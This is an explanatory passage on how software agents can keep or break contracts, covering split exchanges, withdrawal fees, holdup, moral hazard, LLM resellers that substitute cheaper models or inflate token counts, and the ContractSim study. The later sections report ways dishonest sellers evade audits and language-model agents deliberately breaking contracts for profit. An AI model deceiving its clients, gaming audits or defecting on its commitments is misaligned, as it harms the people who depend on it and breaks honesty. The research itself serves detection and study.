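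Equal payments are not always the best choice. In the labelling deal, the client could pay 20 before each of the first three batches, 25 before the fourth and the last 15 after it. The contractor then never gains by leaving, and the client's largest gain falls from 25 to 15. No schedule can do better than this, as a short calculation shows. Just before a delivery, let $C$ be the cost of all the work still to do, including this delivery, and let $R$ be the money the client still owes. Let $V$ be the value to the client of the work that will remain after the delivery. The contractor's gain from leaving just before the delivery is $C - R$, and the client's gain from leaving just after it is $R - V$. Together these come to

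$$(C - R) + (R - V) = C - V$$

A payment schedule can shift the gain from leaving between the agents, but it cannot reduce the total, because payments cancel out when the two agents' gains are added. For the last batch, $C$ is 15 and $V$ is 0, so the two exit costs must add up to at least 15. With exit costs of 10 for the contractor and 5 for the client, the deal is still possible if the client pays all but 5 of the price before the last batch and the remaining 5 afterwards.

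The agents can reduce the total exit costs they need by making the last part cheaper. If they divide the labelling into twelve parts that cost 5 each, exit costs of 5 are enough. They can also change the order. If four batches cost the contractor 30, 15, 10 and 5, the agents need exit costs of 30 when the most expensive batch comes last, but only 5 when the cheapest does. Sandholm and Lesser have a fast algorithm that finds a safe order whenever there is one, provided that the parts are independent. When the cost or value of a part depends on which parts came before it, finding a safe order is too hard to do quickly in general.

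Sandholm designed a planner that would do this for human traders. The user enters graphs of how the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost build up during the delivery, and states how much profit each side would give up to protect its reputation. The planner looks for a safe exchange with as few parts as possible, because every extra payment and delivery takes time and may carry a fee. If there is no safe exchange, it warns the user. The main alternative was a trusted third party, which at the time charged about 5% of the price. On the labelling contract that would be 5, so splitting it into twelve parts is worthwhile only if the extra transfers cost less than that.

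Some goods can't be delivered in parts, such as the answer to a single yes-or-no question, which gives the client all the value at once. Cryptographers have found ways to split a few goods that look indivisible. *Practical and Provably Secure Release of a Secret and Exchange of Signatures* (Damgård, 1995) presents a protocol in which a sender releases a secret little by little, and the receiver can verify each piece as it arrives. Two parties can use it to exchange digital signatures on a contract without either of them having to sign first.

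### Items that are worthless to the agent holding them

Splitting an exchange makes the last transfer smaller but never removes it. Agents can also arrange the exchange so that the giver loses nothing by making the last transfer. Sandholm and Wang's exceptions to the impossibility result use "one-way items", which are valuable to the agent that receives them but not to the agent that gives them up.

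One such item is half of a digital coin. Jakobsson (1995) calls an exchange fair if neither party can get the item it wants without handing over the item it offered, and proposes "ripping" coins to make payments fair. In the labelling deal, the client would rip a coin worth 100 and send the contractor one half, which nobody can spend on its own, before the work starts. The contractor would deliver all four batches, and the client would then send the other half.

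The client loses the 100 as soon as it rips the coin. After the delivery it has 160 − 100 = 60 whether or not it sends the second half, so it gains nothing by leaving. The contractor gains nothing by leaving early either, because it has no money it can spend until the end. The exchange therefore meets the condition even when both exit costs are zero.

Sandholm and Wang add a new mechanism, reputation locking, which uses an agent's record of past deals in a similar way. Suppose the client lets the contractor lock the client's record with a cryptographic key, so that the client cannot show it to anyone else until the contractor unlocks it. The contractor delivers the labels, the client pays, and the contractor unlocks the record. A client whose record is worth more than 100 will pay to get it back, and the contractor loses nothing by unlocking it.

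In both mechanisms, one agent neither gains nor loses at the last step by doing what it promised. Game theorists call this a weak equilibrium, because that agent would do just as well by breaking its promise. If it costs the client even 0.01 to send the second half of the coin, the client does better to keep it. Even if sending it costs nothing, a careless or spiteful client might keep it, and the contractor would lose the 60 it spent on the work. This weakness is hard to avoid when exit is free. The last transfer must not make the giver worse off and will rarely make it better off, so the giver will usually be indifferent at best.

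Finished labels can also be a one-way item. If the contractor labels all the images before handing over any, and nobody else wants the labels, it loses almost nothing by sending the files. The client can then pay 100 first without giving the contractor a reason to keep the labels. But the contractor has taken a different risk, because it has spent 60 on labels that only this client will buy.

### Leaving for a fee

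Leaving the contract can also benefit both sides, depending on the size of the penalty. It did under the leveled commitment contract with a penalty of 80.

Suppose that before the labelling begins, someone offers the contractor another job on which it would gain 90, and it has time for only one. If the cancellation fee is 30, the contractor will take the new job, since 90 − 30 = 60 is more than the 40 it would gain from labelling. The client receives 30 instead of the 60 it expected. Together, the two agents gain 90, but they would have gained 100 if the contractor had stayed.

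With a fee of 60, the contractor would keep only 30 by leaving, less than the 40 it gains by staying, so it stays. It would still leave for a job worth 120, because it would keep 60 after paying the fee. The client would then receive 60, as much as it would have gained from the labels, and their combined gain would rise to 120.

| Fee | Job worth 90 | Job worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Contractor leaves, total 90 | Contractor leaves, total 120 |
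| 60 | Contractor stays, total 100 | Contractor leaves, total 120 |
| 100 | Contractor stays, total 100 | Contractor stays, total 100 |

A fee of 60 gives the best result in both columns because it equals the client's loss. The contractor then leaves only for jobs worth more than 100, which are the jobs that increase the total. Courts aim for the same amount when they award expectation damages. *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003) defines these as the value of the goods to the buyer minus the price, here 160 − 100 = 60.

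The client's loss if the contractor leaves changes as the work proceeds, and the fee for leaving should change with it. If the client has paid for two batches and received them, it expects to gain only 30 more, so the fee should be 30. If it has also paid in advance for the third, the fee should be 55, to cover the refund of 25. If the client has paid the whole price before any work starts, the fee should be 160. With a fee of only 60, the contractor could leave at once and keep 40, as much as it would earn by finishing, so it would abandon the job for any other profitable work.

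Sandholm and Lesser keep the fees fixed in their analysis, and each agent decides whether to withdraw after seeing its outside offers but before any work begins. They suggest that in practice fees could rise over time, because agents might otherwise repeatedly cancel and re-sign the same contract as other deals come and go. In the labelling deal, the client's loss falls with each batch it pays for and receives, so a rising fee would eventually keep the contractor from leaving for better jobs.

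The fee has no effect if the contractor can disappear without paying it. In an anonymous market, the agents would therefore have to deposit their fees in advance with someone they both trust. A fee that the client is sure to collect is also an exit cost, so even a small one can make a split exchange safe. For example, a fee of 15 is enough when the client pays 25 before each batch.

### Waiting for the other side to leave first

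When both agents may want to withdraw, each may stay in the contract hoping to collect the other's fee. Suppose the client's fee is 40, equal to the contractor's loss, and the contractor thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the client will withdraw. The contractor has an offer worth 120 and must announce its decision first. If it withdraws, it pays its fee of 60 and keeps 60. If it stays, it has a one-in-four chance of getting both the new job and the client's fee, worth 160 together, and a three-in-four chance of having to do the labelling for 40. Staying is worth 70 on average, so it stays. If the client then doesn't withdraw, the two agents get a total of 100, instead of the 120 they would have had if the contractor had withdrawn.

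More generally, if $q$ is the probability that the client will withdraw, the contractor withdraws only for a job worth more than

$$40 + \frac{60 + 40q}{1 - q}$$

When $q$ is 0, this equals the efficient level of 100. When $q$ is 0.25, it is about 133.

The procedure for withdrawing affects how reluctant agents are to withdraw. If both announce at the same time, and both pay when both withdraw, the contractor's threshold in this example drops to 120. If neither pays when both withdraw, it drops to about 113. An agent that has to announce first is the most reluctant, because once it withdraws, the other agent will certainly stay and collect the fee. The agent that announces second already knows the first agent's decision. If the first agent has stayed, the second withdraws whenever its offer is worth the fee.

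Each agent would therefore like to announce second. Sandholm and Lesser describe a way to remove that advantage without a third party. Each agent encrypts its decision and sends it to the other. They exchange keys only after both have received the encrypted messages, so neither can read the other's decision before committing to its own.

In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, both agents gain from a contract that lets them withdraw for a fee, even though each is reluctant to withdraw. The client expects another contractor to offer a price between 0 and 100, and the contractor expects another client to offer between 0 and 110, with every price in each range equally likely. On average the client expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractor expects to receive 55, so no binding price suits both. They can still agree on a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal fee of 26.25 for the client and 30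 for the contractor. If they announce their decisions at the same time and both pay when both withdraw, the client's average cost is 44.94 instead of 50, and the contractor's average income is 59.81 instead of 55.

In this example, the contractor should withdraw for any offer above 82.5 if it considers only its fee, but it waits for one above 90.24. The client would save money by withdrawing at any price below 26.25, but it waits for one below 20.5. Some offers between these levels go unused, though fewer than under a binding contract, where none could be used.

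Sandholm and Lesser also prove that a contract with withdrawal fees can be better for both agents than any binding contract if the client has some chance of finding a price below what the contractor expects to earn elsewhere, and there is a limit to what the contractor might be offered. The same holds in the reverse case, where the contractor may receive an offer above what the client expects to pay elsewhere.

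Their proof avoids the waiting problem by setting one agent's fee so high that it will never withdraw. The other agent then has no reason to wait, and withdraws only if its outside offer, minus the fee, is worth more than staying. In the labelling deal, suppose the client can never withdraw and the contractor has a one-in-four chance of a job worth 120. If the price drops from 100 to 98 and the contractor's fee is 62, the client gains 62 whether the contractor stays or leaves. The contractor gains 38 if it stays and 58 if it leaves, an average of 43. Under the binding contract at 100, the client would gain 60 and the contractor 40.

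The benefit can disappear if the abandoned agent has lost its other options. A contractor that turned away other work to take the labelling job may have nothing to go back to when the client cancels. If its remaining options are worth too little, the client's withdrawal destroys more value than it creates, and no choice of fees makes the contract better than a binding one. Agents can also cause losses by misjudging the chance of outside offers. When only one agent might receive them, the mistake harms only the agent that makes it. When both might, it can also cost the other agent money, because each agent's decision to hold back from withdrawing depends on what it expects the other to do.

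The choice of procedure matters less if the agents set the price and fees to suit it. Sandholm and Zhou (1999) prove in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* that every procedure then gives the same expected total gain. The result applies to risk-neutral agents, which care only about their average gain and not how much it varies.

### Threats to stop work

An agent that could profitably leave can also stay and ask for better terms. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar analyse such demands between a seller and a buyer, who correspond to the contractor and the client. In their model, the cost of the work rises after the two have signed, and the seller threatens to break the contract unless the buyer pays more. The threat is credible if

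$$C - p > D$$

where $C$ is the new cost, $p$ is the agreed price and $D$ is what breaking the contract would cost the seller in damages and other burdens. The left side is the contractor's gain from leaving and the right side is its exit cost, so a threat is credible in exactly those cases where the contractor would otherwise leave.

Suppose the client pays on delivery and the cost of the labelling rises from 60 to 130 before work begins. The contractor would lose 30 by finishing at the old price. If it would lose only 10 by breaking the contract, its threat to leave is credible, and it needs at least 120 to carry on. If the client could recover only 5 from a contractor that left, it would pay up to 155, so the new price will fall between 120 and 155, depending on how well each side bargains. If the cost had risen only to 105, the contractor would lose 5 by finishing and 10 by leaving, so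 the client could refuse to pay more and still get its labels.

A contractor that has already been paid can credibly threaten to leave even when its costs have not changed. Suppose the client has paid 100 in advance, the contractor has done nothing yet, and its exit cost is 10. Leaving gains the contractor 60 before the exit cost, so it needs at least 50 more to do the work. The client has already lost the 100 and would still gain 160 from the labels, so it might pay almost 160 more. If they settle on 80, the client will have spent 180 on labels worth 160, losing 20 instead of 100. Economists call this holdup. The legal scholar Shavell uses the term for cases where a party to a new or existing contract gives in to a very disadvantageous demand.

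Splitting the exchange protects against unfair renegotiation as well as departure. If neither agent ever gains more than its exit cost by leaving, neither can credibly threaten to leave. Sandholm and Lesser noted in 1995 that their method makes unfair renegotiation harder.

The client's promise of an extra 80 raises the last-move problem again. If the client pays the 80 in advance, the contractor has even more money and still has no reason to work. If the client promises to pay on delivery, it will gain 80 by breaking the promise once it has the labels. The contractor will expect this and leave unless the client's own exit cost is at least 80.

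A court could solve the problem by enforcing the new price, but many legal systems refuse to enforce terms that a party accepted under duress. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that this refusal hurts the party it is meant to protect. When the contractor's threat to leave is credible, the client can no longer get the work done at the old price and must choose between paying more and getting no work. A contractor that knows the courts will cancel the higher price will leave instead of asking for it. They conclude that courts should enforce the new terms whenever the threat was credible, however coercive it was.

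The main objection is that agents might create credible threats on purpose. A contractor could sign at a low price, book its machines for another job on the same days, and truthfully tell the client that it would now lose money by finishing. Elhauge argues that contrived threats can be credible and that the law should deter them. Shavell also thinks holdup can justify legal intervention, by voiding some contracts and limiting the price in others. A client that expects such demands may spend less on preparing for the work, for instance by not reserving computers to train a model on the labels. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that cancelling the new terms doesn't protect this preparation when the threat is credible. The contractor leaves, and the client has reserved computers but no labels, which is usually worse for it than paying more. Their reply is convincing once the threat exists, but enforcing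 the new terms whenever a threat is credible still rewards a contractor for arranging one.

Clients can make threats too. A client that pays on delivery can wait until the contractor has finished all four batches and then offer 30 instead of 100. If nobody else wants the labels and the contractor has no way to enforce the contract, 30 is better than nothing. The threat is credible if the client would lose less by breaking its word than the 70 it saves. A client that still holds half of a ripped coin can similarly demand a refund before sending that half. The client loses nothing by withholding it, so the contractor cannot dismiss the threat as a bluff.

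These calculations assume that each agent knows the other's costs. When the contractor says its costs have risen to 130 and asks for 120, the client may have no way to check. If the client accepts, it gains 40. If it refuses, it gains 60 if the contractor was bluffing and 5 if it was telling the truth. The client should therefore refuse only if it thinks the claim has less than about a 36% chance of being true. If it thinks the chance is higher, a contractor whose costs have not changed can collect the extra 20.

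## Execution: underperformance the client cannot see

A contractor can also defect without leaving. Suppose it delivers all four batches on time but labels the images carelessly, perhaps by only glancing at each one or by using a cheaper program than it promised. The work then costs it 30 instead of 60, so at the agreed price of 100 it gains 70 instead of 40. If careless labels are worth only 100 to the client, the client gains nothing instead of 60. Exit costs don't prevent this, because the contractor never exits. A contractor that charges by quantity can also do the work properly but bill for more than it did.

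Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a client that sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. The result depends on luck as well as effort, so a bad result doesn't prove that the contractor was careless. If the client could see the effort, it could use a "forcing contract", which penalises the contractor for anything less than the agreed effort. Because it can't, it has to make pay depend on the result.

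### How much pay must depend on the result

Suppose the client inspects a sample of the labels and either passes or fails the work. It pays $w_P$ for a pass and $w_F$ for a fail. Careful work passes with probability $p_H$ and careless work with probability $p_L$, and carelessness saves the contractor $c$. By being careful, the contractor raises its expected pay by $(p_H - p_L)(w_P - w_F)$ and gives up the saving $c$. It therefore does at least as well by being careful if

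$$w_P - w_F \ge \frac{c}{p_H - p_L}$$

This incentive condition is the two-outcome case of a constraint in Holmstrom's model, that the agent will choose whichever action is best for itself.

In the labelling deal, carelessness saves the contractor 30. If careful work passes 95% of the time and careless work 45%, the payment for a pass must exceed the payment for a fail by at least 30/0.5 = 60. The client could pay 103 for a pass and 43 for a fail. A careful contractor then receives 100 on average and gains 40, as before. A careless one receives 70 on average and also gains 40, so a gap slightly above 60 makes careful work the better choice.

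The required gap grows quickly as the inspection gets weaker. In this table, careful work always passes 95% of the time and earns 100 on average:

| Chance that careless work passes | Smallest gap | Pay for a pass | Pay for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 60 | 103 | 43 |
| 0.70 | 120 | 106 | −14 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 115 | −185 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 130 | −470 |

If careless work passes as often as careful work, no difference in pay between accepted and rejected work is large enough to give the agent a reason to be careful. A large difference also gives a client that does its own judging more reason to reject good labels, since it saves the whole difference each time.

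### Contractors that cannot pay or dislike risk

A negative payment in the table is a fine. Holmstrom notes that the agent's wealth limits how low its pay can go, which economists call limited liability. A software agent with no funds, trading under a name it can abandon, cannot pay a fine. In the second row, the client would then have to pay 0 for a fail and 120 for a pass. A careful contractor would receive 114 on average and gain 54, leaving 46 for the client. Economists call pay set high to secure effort an efficiency wage, which Rasmusen (2005) covers in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*.

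In the third row, the client would have to pay 300 for a pass, an average of 285, to get labels worth 160. It would do better to order careless labels openly for, say, 60, which would leave 40 for the client and 30 for the contractor. If the contractor can put down a deposit before it starts, fines become possible again.

Large gaps are also a problem for a risk-averse contractor. Under the contract in the last row, a careful contractor still loses 470 one time in twenty through bad luck, so a risk-averse one will want more than 100 on average to accept it. A risk-neutral contractor will accept it without extra pay if it can afford the fines, and Harris and Raviv (1979) show that a client gains nothing from monitoring such a contractor.

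The client then has to choose between paying for that risk and accepting less effort. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The best contract pays a fixed wage if the owner can see the effort, but pays more the longer the machine runs if the owner can see only when it breaks down. Under the second contract, the repairman puts in half as much effort, the machine runs for half as long on average, and a combined measure of the two parties' welfare is a quarter lower.

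Holmstrom also proves that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A labelling client might use a record of how long the contractor spent on each image, even though a slow worker can still be careless. The best contract adjusts pay according to how strong the evidence of low effort is. An accuracy of 60%, which a careful contractor almost never produces, should reduce its pay much more than an accuracy of 93%.

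For software agents, limited wealth is probably the bigger obstacle, because a company whose agents do thousands of small jobs can average out bad luck.

### Choosing between monitoring, incentives and trust

The client can also pay to observe the contractor's effort directly. In the second row of the table, bonuses without fines cost the client 114 on average. If the client could watch the contractor, it could pay 100 for careful labelling and nothing otherwise, so watching is worthwhile if it costs less than 14.

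*Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) models a client that makes this choice for every job. The client can trust a contractor's general record and pay a flat price, monitor the effort and pay for that, or pay by result. It can also pay by result while counting the effect on the contractor's reputation as part of the reward or penalty, or hire nobody. When paying by result, the client looks for the cheapest contract that satisfies the incentive condition and gives the contractor at least as much as it would get by declining. It then compares the best contracts across all available contractors.

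Monitoring in this model also shows the client how much effort changes a particular contractor's chance of success. The client needs to know this to apply the incentive condition, and it can learn it only by seeing effort and results together. It values this information by imagining that it observes one success and one failure, then recalculating how well it could do on the next job. It monitors only if the improvement is worth more than the cost of monitoring.

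Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 clients and 500 contractors over 500 rounds. The agents met in groups of ten that broke up after five rounds, and each agent had a 1% chance of being replaced each round, so clients often dealt with strangers. A client gained 12 from a success, lost 1 from a failure, and gave up 2 to monitor.

| Methods available to clients | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
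| Trust in the general record only | 1.8 |
| Pay by result, no monitoring | About 0 |
| Pay by result or monitor | About 2.4 |
| Pay by result, monitor or use reputation | About 3.6 |

Clients that paid by result without ever monitoring did worse than clients that simply trusted their contractors, because they never learned how much difference effort made. When monitoring was available, clients monitored heavily at first and less as they got to know the contractors, but they never stopped entirely because new contractors kept arriving. Reputation helped because a contractor that fails has to accept lower pay on its next job. This penalty replaces part of the pay gap and costs the client nothing.

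The model assumes contractors truthfully tell clients what each level of effort costs them. A real contractor has a reason to exaggerate the cost of careful work, because the client uses that figure to set the contractor's pay.

### Sellers that substitute a cheaper model

Hidden action is already a problem in the market for access to language models. A client sends a prompt to a seller, receives text and pays per token, which is a word or part of one. The seller may be the model's developer, a company that hosts models anyone can download, or a gateway that passes requests on to others. Because the client sees only the text, a seller can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes other ways gateways may fall short, such as shortening prompts or answers and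 charging for tokens the model never processed.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by fingerprinting, which means sending a model selected questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one requested. At two resellers, requests for GPT-5 produced answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small free model. In trials where the true model was known, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest sellers and missed 5% of substitutions.

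A client that checks only a few answers may not notice that a reseller has substituted another model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" matched the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 42.9% on a test of graduate-level science, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. A bad result doesn't prove substitution. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint was correct at all three. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

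A seller can also save money by serving a compressed copy of the right model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests on compressed copies and considered how a dishonest seller might get past each:

| Test | Result with compressed copies | What can defeat the test |
|---|---|---|
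| Train a program to recognise each model's style | About 50% correct, no better than guessing | Compression is enough |
| Ask the model what it is | Reveals the model's family but not its size or precision | Telling the model to give another name |
| Compare a batch of answers statistically with genuine ones | Detects fewer than 20% of cases for smaller models | For larger models, substituting only 20% of answers |
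| Ask standard exam questions | 77.8% correct, against 78.2% for the original Llama 3 70B | Sending recognised exam questions to the real model |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave to each token | The strongest evidence, though it varies with hardware and software | Not publishing the probabilities |

Later tests are better at detecting sellers that substitute only some answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the advertised model on their own computer and calculate how improbable each returned answer is under that model. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

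$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ measures how improbable token $t$ was, $H_t$ is its average for tokens the advertised model would produce at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. Honest sellers use different settings, some of which make all their answers more random or more predictable. The test therefore first adjusts one setting, the temperature, so that the batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the seller if there are more than honest settings would explain.

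Mei and colleagues tested two models of about 30 billion parameters. With 200 requests, the test flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, held to the same standard on honest sellers, detected none of the 10% substitutions Mei and colleagues tried them on. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. The test also flagged one seller in 79% to 99% of audits because that seller adds its own instructions to every prompt, which its documentation discloses.

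The incentive condition determines how large a fine this audit needs. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. When answers were long and the previous version wrote 10% of them, the audit caught one such seller 69% of the time and flagged honest sellers at most 0.2% of the time, so the fine has to be about 1.5 times what the seller saves between audits. With short answers, the audit caught the seller 33% of the time and flagged honest sellers at most 3.5% of the time, so the fine has to be 3.4 times the saving. A seller that substitutes only 5% of the short answers saves half as much, but the audit catches it 9% of the time, so the fine has to be 18 times that smaller saving. When the previous version came from its developer's own platform and wrote 10% of the long answers, the audit never caught the substitution, so no fine would work.

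This method requires a copy of the advertised model, so an outside client cannot use it on models that developers keep private. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) requires only a trusted source of genuine answers. It uses requests for random numbers or strings, because each model favours some choices over others. For pairs of models whose choices differ enough, the test detected substitution 85% of the time on average when another model wrote 30% of the answers, with 1.7% false alarms. For a previously seen substitute, it could also estimate the substituted share to within 4 percentage points. However, requests for random numbers are unusual, so a seller could recognise them and send them to the real model. The paper also cites work showing that a seller can train a weak model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

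Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. A chip with a protected area can certify which program and model it ran. Running in this mode reduced output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But the method works only if sellers adopt it, and clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Inflated token counts

A seller can also use the advertised model but overstate how many tokens it produced. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the seller could report it as four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the client would pay twice as much for the same word.

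One response is to require sellers to publish the probabilities of the tokens they report, so that clients can challenge unlikely ones. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this makes finding the longest believable list of tokens computationally hard in general. But a dishonest seller can still overcharge with a simple method that doesn't find the longest list. With one small Llama model, the overcharge was up to 11.2% under loose rules for a believable token, 1.8% under tighter rules and 0.28% under the tightest. These figures come from a setting that makes the model's answers unusually varied.

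Artola Velasco and colleagues recommend charging per character instead. A client can count characters itself, and the price of "Damascus" is the same however the seller divides it into tokens. In the incentive condition, charging per character reduces the saving $c$ to zero, so the client needs neither an inspection nor a fine. They prove that, among prices that add up a separate charge for each token, only those with a fixed price for each character remove the reason to misreport. Sellers would earn more on some texts than others, because their costs still depend on the number of tokens, but they could set the price to keep the same average margin.

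Charging per character doesn't help when the client cannot see the text. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and sellers often charge for it while showing only a summary. According to *CoIn* (2025), the reasoning often has at least ten times as many tokens as the answer. *CoIn* proposes that an outside auditor check whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes PALACE, which predicts from the question and answer how long the reasoning should have been.

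Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, show that a dishonest seller can get past both audits because it supplies the evidence the auditor examines. They inflated the count by an average of 1,469% under *CoIn*, which would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. Under PALACE, they raised the predicted length by 247%. Even when the client could see all the reasoning, they overcharged by 51% without failing a third audit, which checks whether a seller's counts are plausible over many requests.

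Auditors can make fabricated reasoning harder to pass off by keeping part of the test secret. When the auditor using *CoIn* chose its scoring program only after the seller had submitted its evidence, the share of fabricated reasoning that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable bill needs evidence the seller doesn't control, such as a count from trusted hardware. For hidden reasoning, the hardware must also certify that the model produced the text while answering the request, because the seller could otherwise give the hardware invented text to count.

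A seller can inflate the bill even when the token count is accurate. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) classifies adding irrelevant or low-effort text to the reasoning as a form of token inflation. If the model actually generates that text, a trusted meter will count it correctly and the client will pay for it.

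## How often language-model agents break their contracts

The exit condition shows when an agent would profit from breaking a contract, but not how often an agent in that position breaks it. Sajja and Zimmermann measured this in the second half of ContractSim, where language models carry out catering contracts instead of negotiating them. Both sides see every payment and every dish, so neither can hide a shortfall.

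### The catering game

A contract runs for 11 weeks. In the six odd-numbered weeks, the customer (the client) decides how much to pay. In the five weeks between them, the caterer (the contractor) buys ingredients, cooks and delivers. Once the contract begins, they cannot talk or renegotiate, and there are no refunds.

The models performed contracts that Sajja and Zimmermann had found by computer search, each of which gave both sides at least as much as no deal. If the models had performed contracts they negotiated themselves, a high breach rate might only have meant that they wrote contracts nobody could keep. Sajja and Zimmermann used 180 contracts, spread over six environments, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of contingency clauses.

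Under one of the contracts, a caterer must deliver two pizzas, two pastas and two soups every production week for a total of $180. The customer owes $62 in week 1, $68 in week 3, and then $12, $31, $1 and $6. The caterer would gain most by leaving just after the second payment. It would have received $130 and be owed only $50 more, while the ingredients for the four remaining deliveries would cost about $96 at average prices, so stopping would leave it about $46 better off. The customer would gain only by leaving after the last delivery, when it still owes $6.

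Each model played both roles against three programs. The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it. A second program keeps the contract whatever the other side does. The exploiter never pays as the customer and never cooks as the caterer. A language model played one side in 3,240 of the 4,860 games, and programs played both sides in the rest for comparison.

### Breaches against a cooperative partner

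The table gives the share of games with the conditional complier in which each agent broke the contract first. A single short payment or delivery counts as a breach, unless a contingency clause excuses it. All three models date from 2026.

| Agent | As client | As contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 2.8% |

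GPT-5.6-Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. As a client, it met its obligations in 83% of weeks, which is almost exactly five payments out of six. The conditional complier cannot retaliate by withholding food, because it has already delivered all of it.

These breaches were profitable. As a client, a program that kept every contract gained about $144 on average. GPT-5.6-Sol gained $22 more than that, Gemini 3.6 Flash $12 more and Claude Opus 5 $3 more. As a caterer, the program earned $49, compared with about $55 for GPT-5.6-Sol, $54 for Claude Opus 5 and $41 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which broke the fewest contracts. When Sajja and Zimmermann excluded profits from the weeks in which an agent was in breach, all three models did worse than the program in both roles, so their advantage came from breaking contracts and not from better planning.

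The models were also fairly good at protecting themselves. When the exploiter broke the contract first and the model had a later chance to respond, the model stopped performing its side at some point in at least 89.5% of games, though some models were slow to stop. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average by buying ingredients for a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought none and lost nothing.

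Sajja and Zimmermann repeated part of the test with the same rules but replaced the caterer with a hotel cleaning firm or a company selling AI computing services, and made the sums of money 100 or 1,000 times larger. With both roles and all three opponents combined, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of the catering games, 44% of the cleaning games and 57% of the computing games. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 58% to 63% to 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's stayed between 23% and 27%. The incentives were the same in all three stories, so either the wording or the larger sums changed what two of the models did. A breach rate measured in one kind of business may not predict the rate in another well.

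### Unable or unwilling

Sajja and Zimmermann call all of these breaches defections, but some were accidents. A caterer may intend to deliver but run out of mozzarella. Clients have no such excuse, because they hold the money and know the schedule from the start.

In the uncertain environments, the models' breach rate stayed roughly level as the satisfaction probability rose from 55% to 95%. Contingency clauses that forgive some shortfalls did not lower it either. If caterers usually broke contracts because they could not keep them, they should have broken fewer when the contracts were easier to keep.

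One weakness of this comparison is that the main experiments used a single fixed set of random draws for prices, losses and spoilage, and those draws seem to have been favorable. The complying program failed to meet its contract in only 5 of 180 games, although some contracts started with only slightly better than even odds of success. The difficult contracts may therefore have been barely harder in practice than the easy ones. But the program's record also shows that a competent caterer could have kept almost all of the contracts.

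The other approach was to read what the models wrote before they acted. Claude Opus 5.5, a later 2026 model, gave the first breach in each game one of three labels, using the agent's reasoning from that week and the history of orders, deliveries and payments. A breach was deliberate if the agent knowingly did less than it owed for profit. It was a planning failure if the agent meant to comply but lacked the ingredients or the cash, or did something other than what it had planned. The third label was for agents that had misread the contract and thought they were complying.

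| Agent and role | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, client | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, client | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, client | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, contractor | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, contractor | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, contractor | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

When each model is weighted equally, an average of 93.6% of the clients' breaches and 55.6% of the contractors' were deliberate. If each breach counts equally instead, the contractors' figure rises to about 66%, because Claude Opus 5 broke the most contracts as a caterer and nearly always did so deliberately. In one game, it delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. It then worked out that losing those payments would cost it less than cooking, which is the exit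 condition, and stopped.

Sajja and Zimmermann describe this analysis as preliminary, and it has several weaknesses. One model assigned all the labels in a single pass, and it came from the same family as one of the models it was judging. It could not classify 63 of the 162 breaches GPT-5.6-Sol committed as a client, because they came without usable reasoning. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its decision. The clients' figure is still easy to believe, since it is hard to withhold a scheduled payment by accident, but the contractors' figure is much less certain.

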